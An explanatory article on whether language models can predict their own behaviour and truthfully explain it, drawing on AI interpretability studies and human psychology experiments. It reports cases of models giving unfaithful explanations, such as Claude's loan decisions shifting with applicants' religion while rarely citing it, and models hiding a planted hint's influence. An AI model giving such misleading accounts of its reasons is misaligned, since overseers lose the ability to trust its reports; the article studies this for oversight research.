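# Self-Prediction and Self-Explanation in Language Models

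## Asking a model what it will do and asking it why

Users can ask a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, what it would do in some situation or why it did something. The answer to the first question is a self-prediction, and the answer to the second is a self-explanation. Both are usually written in fluent first-person English. The wording gives little sign of whether either is true, and the two have to be checked in different ways.

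An experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, played a loan officer and approved or rejected synthetic applications. Two applications were identical, including the finances, except for a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either case. Both times it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, treating it as a decisive problem in the rejection and as tolerable in the approval.

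Suppose a tester goes further than the study did. She opens a fresh conversation, pastes in the approved application, and asks Claude how it would decide. Claude says it would approve. She can check this by submitting the application in the usual way and seeing whether Claude approves it. The only complication is that a model's output is partly random, so she may want to submit the application thirty times and count the approvals.

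Then she asks why. Claude says that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs the debt. She can't compare this explanation with the real cause of the approval, because running the model doesn't reveal it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty, since researchers usually don't know what really caused a model's behavior. The tester can still edit the sentence on religion and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one response per version, so any single reversal could be chance. Across 2,500 applications, however, Claude approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in a million such studies. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The gap is good evidence that religion affected some decisions,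 but it doesn't settle whether religion affected this one.

The difference matters because people already rely on both kinds of answer, including to oversee AI systems. If models that predict themselves well also explained themselves truthfully, testers could use a model's predictions, which are easy to check, to decide whether to trust its explanations. If the two abilities are not linked, a model that predicts its own behavior very well may still give false reasons for it.

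### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text, called the prompt, and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a word or part of a word; for Claude, it is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on at once. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

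A forward pass is one run of the model from text to next-token probabilities. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state or activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this list changes as it passes through the model's stack of layers. Each layer adds a contribution from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a contribution from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into probabilities. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) presents a network whose hidden states hold only two numbers each, small enough for a person to follow every step. A commercial model's hidden states hold thousands of numbers each, across dozens of layers, which is a large part of why nobody can read the cause of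 a decision directly from them.

The decision itself, by contrast, is easy to read. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage test in which the experimenters blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The letter with the higher score was the decision, and the gap between the two scores measured the model's confidence.

Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights until it is good at predicting the next word in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on additional data, for instance to make it a helpful assistant. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that neither stage normally rewards a model for predicting its own behavior in another conversation. Any ability to do so is either a by-product of other training or the result of training that researchers added on purpose.

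Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Claude's remarks about debt in the loan study were part of a chain of thought, whereas the tester's "why?" prompts an explanation after the answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model generates the answer from text that includes it. But it is still output, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that it may justify an answer without revealing where the answer came from.

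Two conversations with the same model share only its weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a stateless interface, where the developer resends the whole conversation with each new message, although a feature in beta testing can store a conversation for a short time to avoid this. Assistants that seem to remember last week's conversations rely on surrounding software that keeps records and builds the prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness.

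When the tester opens her fresh conversation, Claude has no trace of having seen the application before. When she asks "why?" in the original conversation, the prompt contains the application and a reply attributed to Claude. Claude may not have written that reply, because developers can insert assistant messages, and a question about an inserted message looks the same as a question about a genuine one. Even when the reply is genuine, the explanation comes from further forward passes that run after the decision. As Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses in *What Would Falsify It?*, nothing guarantees that these passes use the internal state that drove the decision. The model may infer a likely reason from the written answer, as a stranger reading the transcript would.

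### Terms and notation

Let x be an input, such as the loan application with its instructions. Then f(x) is what the model does on x, p(x) is its prediction of what it would do, and e(x) is the reason it gives for what it did. If the output varies between runs, f(x) is the distribution of outputs.

A **self-prediction** is correct when p(x) matches f(x). *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests this by describing a prompt to the model as a hypothetical, asking about its response, and then running the same prompt in a separate context. The question is about a property of the response, such as whether the number it would give is even, because a model asked for the response itself could get it right by ignoring the word "suppose" and answering the prompt. The paper then compares p(x) with that property of f(x). A model could succeed through self-simulation, working out its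 own answer internally and reporting on it. A model's forecasts of its own errors are also self-predictions, and researchers assess their calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right.

A correct self-prediction can be weak evidence of self-knowledge. If a model approves 80% of applications, a rule that always says "approve" will be right 80% of the time, and an outsider who knows something about lending may do better. Self-predictions therefore need to be compared with an **observer baseline**, which is how well an outsider does at the same task. Only a model that beats an outsider with the same public evidence gives any sign of privileged access to itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave models the exact questions from nine behavioral tests and asked how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pushback.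 The predicted rates correlated with the measured ones at 0.24 on average. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, so the 0.24 is not evidence of privileged access.

A **self-explanation** is a model's statement of why it gave an output. The term does not imply that the model looked inward to produce the statement. The explanation is **faithful** if it names what actually drove the behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasoning. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also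 argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. An account of the loan decision that mentions the debt but omits religion could be partly faithful.

Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report faithful when it matches the model's behavior, whatever produced the match, so a lucky guess would count. Only the stricter sense, which concerns causes, keeps explanation distinct from prediction.

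A prediction p(x) can always be compared with the model's actual output f(x). An explanation e(x) has no equivalent to compare it with, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. The most common proxy is the counterfactual, a changed version of the input. For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation script, and in 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the model made the error in 1 of 30 runs. This result supports an explanation that attributes the error to the misleading names rather than the arithmetic. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead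 tests whether reading a model's explanation helps observers predict its answers on related inputs. Both methods check an explanation against the model's behavior on other inputs, because running the model can only show what it does. An explanation can therefore pass these tests and still omit a cause that the researchers did not vary.

A self-report is **grounded** if the state or process it describes produced it, so a correct report can still be ungrounded. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, is correct, but it may only be repeating its training text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly requires a causal process that links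 the state to the report. The requirement applies to both predictions and explanations. If Claude attributes a rejection to debt because loan officers usually do, and debt really did drive the rejection, the explanation is faithful but not grounded.

**Confabulation** is a sincere and plausible account of one's own behavior that is not based on access to its causes. The term comes from the study of people. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya and cites Tim's confidence and greater experience, although Arya performed as well and had as much experience. The director is sincere, but she is unaware of the bias that may have shaped her choice, and she gives the kind of reason that usually explains a hiring decision. Bortolotti defines confabulation by its poor grounding rather than its falsehood, because a person may name the true cause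 by accident. The word "sincere" is awkward for a language model, where it can mean little more than that there is no evidence of deception, such as an instruction to hide the reason.

Confabulation is harder to establish than unfaithfulness. Eftekharizadeh began multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. This raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they chose it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Explanations that leave out such a strong influence are unfaithful. But the transcripts are not enough to determine whether the models produced these explanations without using the expert's sentence, which would be confabulation in the strict sense, or used it and did not mention it.

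### Four combinations

A model can predict its behavior well or badly and explain it well or badly, in any combination. Suppose a sentence about religion actually caused an application to be approved.

| | Explanation names the cause | Explanation misses the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | The model says it would approve, approves, and names the sentence on religion. | The model says it would approve, approves, and credits the applicant's finances. |
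| **Prediction wrong** | The model says it would reject, approves, and names the sentence on religion. | The model says it would reject, approves, and credits the applicant's finances. |

A right prediction with a wrong explanation would mislead the tester most, because the model passes every check she can easily run. A model can also predict wrongly and then explain correctly, because when it explains, it has access to the decision, which it did not have when it predicted.

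The experiments on people and models in the following sections belong in different places in this table. Many test only prediction or only explanation, so their results can be placed in a row or a column but not in a single cell. To place a result in a cell, an experimenter has to test both abilities on the same behavior and know enough about what caused that behavior to judge whether the explanation is correct.

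## What predicting requires and what explaining requires

Predicting an output and naming its cause require different things, so a model may be able to do one and not the other. How much the two abilities can differ depends partly on how the model makes its predictions.

### Three ways to predict oneself

In **self-simulation**, a model predicts its output by running the same computation that would produce it. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks what the second character of the model's answer would be if it completed "Near the summits of Mount". The model would compute "Fuji" internally, extract the second character, and output only "u". Both steps have to fit into the layers of one forward pass. That is feasible for a single word, but a film review takes hundreds of passes, each depending on the tokens picked before it. Binder and colleagues suggest that this is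 why their models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a review. They offer self-simulation as a hypothesis and did not look for it inside the models.

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can avoid this limit by drafting the review and then describing the draft. *Me, Myself, and π* distinguishes this text-based self-simulation from introspection.

A model can also recall stored facts about itself. In training, it may have learned its name, or learned from a lot of negative feedback that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. Recall requires no simulation, but the fact has to be in the training data or follow from it, and still be true. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the training also changed that behavior, so a tuned model partly described how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

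Finally, a model can infer its behavior from general knowledge of how AI systems behave. This works to the extent that the model is typical. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behavior from the average measured behavior of other models, without asking the model anything. These predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with actual behavior, compared with 0.24 when models predicted themselves. The correlation was 0.83 for predicting which subjects are hard for a model, where models are largely alike, and −0.09 on one test of whether AI agents violate policies, where models differ much more.

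### Which of these give privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as its example of privileged access. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while anyone else has to infer it from what they do or say. Researchers test for privileged access in language models by comparing the model with an outsider, much as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson did with people in 1977. The result depends on what the outsider is given.

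Binder and colleagues say that a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the same training data, does not. Inference from general knowledge fails this test because the stronger model can make the same inference. Recall fails too, because the stronger model has the data that contained the fact. Self-simulation can pass because having the first model's training data does not enable the stronger model to run the first model.

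Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* sets a stricter standard by giving the outsider equal computing resources and access to the model's inputs and outputs. An outsider who can submit prompts can run the same simulations, so self-simulation alone no longer gives the model an advantage. The tester in the loan example is such an outsider, so an accurate self-prediction saves her some effort but gives her no information she couldn't get herself. It would be more useful in situations she can't easily stage, such as a long task involving many people.

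When a model predicts its own behavior better than an outsider does, that also doesn't show that it is aware of its own workings. Lindsey concludes from several studies that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but he does not take this as evidence that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

### A perfect predictor with a false reason

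Suppose a model decides 100 loan applications entirely by postcode. The applicant's income points to the same decision as the postcode in 80 of them and to the opposite decision in the other 20. The model predicts its decisions by self-simulation, and it gives "income" as the reason whenever the tester asks for one.

| | Income and postcode agree (80 cases) | Income and postcode conflict (20 cases) | Total right |
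|---|---|---|---|
| Self-simulation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Decision implied by "income" | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Decision implied by "postcode" | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The predictions are perfect because the simulation repeats the whole computation, including the effect of the postcode. But the simulation returns only a decision and doesn't have to identify the postcode as the feature responsible, so when the tester asks why, the model may give the reasons lenders usually give. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes this combination as "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator". Wang is writing about models that explain human decisions, but in both cases accurate predictions of choices are not evidence about what caused them.

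The false reason would also do fairly well in a casual check. If the tester compared it with ten randomly chosen applications, all ten would fit about one time in ten. An observer who was right half the time by guessing would be right 80% of the time after reading "income". This rise of 30 percentage points is the explanation's simulatability gain, and it is real even though the explanation is false. Only the 20 conflicting cases can distinguish the two reasons, and in those cases applicants gain or lose a loan because of where they live.

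A model might also explain its decisions correctly but predict them badly. For example, it might correctly report that it decides by postcode but be unable to identify which postcodes it favors. To predict a decision, the model has to work out what the postcode leads to in that case, whereas an explanation only has to identify postcode as the feature that matters.

### Working out the reason from altered inputs

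A good reply to the postcode example is that a model that can simulate itself on any application can also do so on edited ones. Suppose the model predicts that it would approve an applicant with a low income and a favored postcode. The tester asks what it would do if the income were high, and it still predicts approval. She then asks what it would do if the postcode were a disfavored one, and it predicts rejection. She can conclude that the postcode made the difference and income didn't, even if the model still gives income as its reason. If a model predicts itself correctly on altered inputs, a questioner could therefore build an explanation from those predictions.

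This fits interventionism, a standard view of causation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarizes it as the view that causal relationships are best understood in terms of what would change if someone intervened on part of a system. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) describes the philosopher James Woodward's version, in which a generalization linking two variables is causal only if it is invariant, meaning roughly that it continues to hold under interventions. One edited application is not enough to establish invariance, so the tester would need to change the postcode in many applications.

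She may also need to change several features at once. Suppose a different model rejects anyone with a bad postcode or a low income, and an applicant has both. Changing only one leaves the rejection in place, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. With ten yes-or-no features, there are ten single edits but 1,024 possible combinations.

Even a complete set of correct predictions would reveal only which features make a difference, not the internal mechanism. One model might have memorized a list of bad postcodes, while another estimates the wealth of each neighborhood and rejects applicants from the poorest. If both methods give the same result for every postcode in use, no edit to an application will distinguish them. For this reason, *Mechanistic?* (2024) excludes tests based only on inputs and outputs from its narrow definition of mechanistic research. Karvonen and colleagues likewise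 say that their explanations are claims about behavior, not internal computation. A behavioral explanation would be enough to show that the lender discriminates by postcode, but it might not be enough to predict what the model will do with a postcode created next year.

A model that has the facts about its own behavior may also fail to state them. To explain a decision from its own predictions, the model would have to choose some edits to the input, predict what it would do on each, compare the results and describe the difference. It could instead give the usual reason for such a decision, and the answer would be just as fluent.

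Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict and to explain their own behavior. For prediction, they showed a model its own transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behavior, then checked its answer against the result of actually running the edit. Two models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Training on open-ended explanations had mixed results. When the researchers planted a hint in the prompt, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviors, the trained explanations helped weaker observer models predict what the model would do, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

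The comparison is not entirely fair to explanation, because the answers used for prediction training came from actual runs, while the explanations came from an AI investigator and were probably wrong in places. The improved predictions also do not show that models simulate themselves. In a further test with two small models, a model trained on the other's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model did.

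Other evidence suggests that explanations sometimes do contain information that outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families. Observers predicted a model's behavior better from its own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning available only to that model, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, had an advantage too.

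### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". A genuine explanation would have to refer to what produced the original output, such as the training data, weights or activations. If the model can't access this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, since the explanation is still generated text with no special link to the mechanism that produced the answer.

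The reliability of an explanation depends on whether the computation that produces it can use information from the earlier computation it describes. The fact that the explanation is itself generated text proves little, because a self-prediction is also generated text and can be right.

When a transformer explains a decision it made earlier in the same conversation, it can draw on more than the words of its earlier answer. As the model processes each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the attention mechanism uses to pass information to later tokens. Software usually caches these results. If it discards them, the model can recompute them from the same text, because the results for a token don't depend on later tokens.

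In *Latent Introspection* (2026), experimenters altered a model's hidden states while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the alteration and asked the model whether they had injected anything. The wording of the first exchange was fixed in advance, so it contained no clue. The model could detect the injection only through the results cached during that exchange.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found such a trace even in networks with random weights, which had not learned anything. They altered the hidden states for one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the hidden state of a later token. After 256 further tokens, the classifier was still right 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% without the alteration.

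So Sarkar's conclusion doesn't hold in principle, because some information about the earlier computation is available. But a model may have the information and not report it. Early in OLMo 3 32B's training, Rubin and colleagues' classifier identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration six layers later. Locating an artificial disturbance is also much simpler than saying why an application was rejected.

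Sarkar also requires more of an explanation than faithfulness. The explanation "postcode" would name the true cause of the lending model's decision without mentioning weights or activations. Sarkar notes that people's explanations of their own behavior are useful even though they rarely refer to low-level psychological or neurological processes. His argument is more convincing as a warning that a model can explain its output without using whatever it retains of the original computation.

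### The dispute over sampling temperature

Even if a model can access some information about its internal states, we still need to define which of its reports count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

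They apply this to two examples. In one, Google's Gemini model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done this, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how people talk about writing. In the other, they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence's style and the model inferred the temperature from that style.

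Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and his temperature caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a process is introspective only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Anyone can read Gemini's sentence and guess the temperature, so Gemini's report would not qualify.

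They also tested the example on four newer models. With temperatures set from 0 to 2, they asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models' temperatures.

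The first result is damaging even on the lightweight definition, which requires reports to be accurate. Comșa and Shanahan had presented a few examples and made no claim about how often the method works. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Models did no better than chance at judging either themselves or others, so there was no successful performance to compare. Temperature is also unlikely to reveal privileged access, because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. The setting is not part of the model's hidden states, and it mainly affects the text, which anyone can read.

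Comșa and Shanahan's definition is close to requiring that a report be accurate and grounded, while Song and colleagues require it to beat an observer baseline. A report can be grounded and still give no advantage over an observer, as when a model correctly infers its temperature from its own text. A model trained on confidential audits of its behavior could repeat the findings and outdo any outsider who hadn't seen them, but its report wouldn't be grounded, because its current states would play no part in producing it. Some researchers also require the model to represent its own state as a state of itself.

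Song and colleagues make a strong practical point about oversight. If an outside model can do equally well from the same text, there is little reason to rely on what a model says about itself. But grounding a report in the model's state has separate value, since a memorized report may stay the same when that state changes.

### Causal bypassing

One way to test whether a report is grounded is to change the state it describes and see whether the report changes too. But the intervention may make the report accurate by a route that doesn't go through that state, which is called **causal bypassing**.

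Suppose developers fine-tune a lending model on thousands of cautious decisions. It now rejects risky applications more often and, when asked, describes itself as cautious. It may be reporting its new tendency, or the training may have separately made it act cautiously and made it more likely to call itself cautious. In the second case, the description would match the behavior without depending on it. If the developers later made the model more willing to take risks, it might still describe itself as cautious.

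Tests that edit the prompt have the same weakness. Suppose a tester adds a sentence about religion, and the model changes its decision and cites religion as the reason. The explanation is faithful, but the model may have cited religion only because the sentence was in the prompt and looked relevant.

One way around this is to choose an intervention that has no obvious direct effect on the report. Altering hidden states while leaving the text unchanged removes the clue in the prompt. But as Rubin and colleagues note, earlier experiments found that such alterations can make models more likely to answer "yes", so a model might seem to detect an alteration that had merely pushed it towards that answer. This could affect any yes-or-no test, including the one in *Latent Introspection*. Asking which of nine sentences was altered avoids the problem, although a model may still be biased towards some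 sentence numbers.

Another approach is to look for a cause that the behavior and the report share. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, such as how much weight to give a washing machine's noise and price. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of how it was choosing had a correlation of only 0.25 with its actual choices. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

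The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter, and measured which parts of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and which to the descriptions. The overlap was greater in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate models' choices and descriptions drew on some of the same learned information, as we would expect if the descriptions were grounded. But a similarity of 0.34 means that much of the computation behind the two still differed.

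## Experiments on people explaining and predicting their own behavior

To check people's explanations of their own behavior, psychologists usually change one feature of a situation for some participants but not others, measure the effect on behavior, and ask the participants whether that feature affected them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, people explain a choice by giving whatever cause seems plausible.

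### Reasons that leave out the cause

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey. They showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

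Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers look along the row before deciding and so favor what they see last. The experiment shows that position affected the group's choices, but we can't tell whether it decided any one person's choice, because some people would have picked the same pair wherever it was placed.

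In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some of the pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, as "ocean–moon" was for Tide. These pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

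When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports didn't match the real influence. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The ratio ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported it than were estimated to have experienced it.

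People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing it changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

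An experiment from 1931 shows both errors. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third credited the hint. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, which he had found to be useless: he twirled a weight on a cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the moving cord hadn't.

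### The theory of shared causal theories

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people can answer such questions easily, even though they can't observe the causes, because they use causal theories, which are general beliefs about what leads to what. Some are explicit rules, such as "stop when the light changes". Others come from the surrounding culture or from experience. If nothing else is available, people can look for a cause that resembles the effect. For example, someone who enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, he has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

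Under this theory, people's explanations can be correct. If a stranger hits you and you later say you dislike him because he hit you, you are right, and anyone else who heard the story would give the same explanation. Explanations should be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and wrong when it is something like position on a table, which hardly anyone would consider a reason to prefer one pair of stockings over another.

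Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested these predictions by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five facts independently. The file could say that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. The fifth fact was whether the participant expected to meet her. The women then rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and said how each fact had influenced each rating.

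A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive. For each rating, Nisbett and Bellows averaged how much participants said each of the five facts had influenced them, did the same for the observers' answers, and compared both sets of averages with the facts' true effects.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' answers |
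|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were very accurate about the intelligence rating, where most people share a clear idea of what should count, and not accurate at all about the other three ratings. The observers did as well as the participants on all four. On intelligence, the observers' answers correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, although they had not judged any applicant.

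Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the answers of observers who have a general description of the situation. Psychologists had previously treated a correct report as a sign of awareness. By the new standard, even the correlation of 0.94 is not evidence that participants observed their own thinking. The observer baseline comes from this criterion, which researchers now apply to language models by using a second model as the observer, a method called cross-prediction.

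The criterion also changes how we should interpret results that seem to support introspection. Earlier studies had found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different test scores or financial indicators. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that these professionals had learned in training what weights to use, so they might be repeating the rules. They suggested asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If those weights predict her own decisions as well as the weights she reports for herself, her report about herself adds nothing. Blandfort and Pawar similarly compare a model's predictions about itself with its predictions about AI agents in general.

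### The limits that Nisbett and Wilson accepted

Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen many situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. They also said they had been bad at this. Most of the features they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence people. This somewhat supports their theory, since the experimenters presumably held the same causal beliefs as everyone else. But we still can't infer from the experiments how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

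They also noted that a person who leaves out one cause may still name a more important one. Even among students who had memorized "ocean–moon", about half of those who answered "Tide" would probably have done so anyway, if this pair had the average effect. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could be a good explanation. Some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Because the experimenters asked their questions after the choice, the results do not rule out that people could notice the process if they were coached or interrupted partway through.

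Nisbett and Wilson's most important concession was that people know their own past, sensations, plans and focus of attention better than observers do, and that this sometimes lets them explain their behavior better. For example, someone who knows he hates strangers slapping him on the back can explain his irritation at a party when a bystander can't. Nisbett and Wilson thought people have access to the contents of their minds, including intermediate results, but not to the operations that lead from one to the next. So they didn't count knowing about such a dislike as access to the process that produced the irritation.

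### Replies from psychologists

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had made their position unfalsifiable and hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. The objection has force because Nisbett and Wilson distinguish mental processes from mental contents. If people explain their own behavior no better than observers do, Nisbett and Wilson can conclude that they lack access to the process. If people do better, Nisbett and Wilson can credit private knowledge of contents, so the result can't easily count as evidence of introspective access.

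Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. The published correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant. If we treat the five facts as a sample of all those that might affect liking, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If each participant started from the shared theory and adjusted it using something she knew about herself, adjustments in opposite directions would cancel out, leaving only the shared theory in the average.

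A partial replication suggests that the result depends on how people make the judgment. In *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) asked some participants to form an impression of the person described and others to memorize the information. As in the original study, participants who formed an impression failed to identify what had influenced their judgments, but the reports of those who memorized the information matched the true influences. One plausible reason is that people who memorize the information make their judgment later, from recalled facts, and so have those facts in mind when they explain it.

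This fits Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which proposed that people can report information if they paid attention to it and still have it in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks for something else, people have to infer it, and the inference may be wrong. The best method is therefore to have people think aloud during a task, or to ask immediately afterwards what they remember thinking. In one set of card-sorting experiments Ericsson and Simon reviewed, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would.

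The wording of the question also affects what people report. In several early studies, people learned to associate one word with a second and the second with a third, which helped them learn a link between the first and the third. When questioned informally at the end, they seemed unaware that the middle word had helped. But when later researchers showed people each word again and asked exactly what came to mind, most reported using at least one of the middle words. People who practiced the final list for ten extra rounds reported fewer middle words, which suggests that they had come to link the words automatically, without noticing any step in between.

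Ericsson and Simon thought that most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review questioned people too late or asked them for the wrong information. Some experimenters asked people why they had taken more electric shocks than average, which invites speculation, or how they would have reacted in a different version of the experiment. People can't answer such questions from memory because they never made the comparison.

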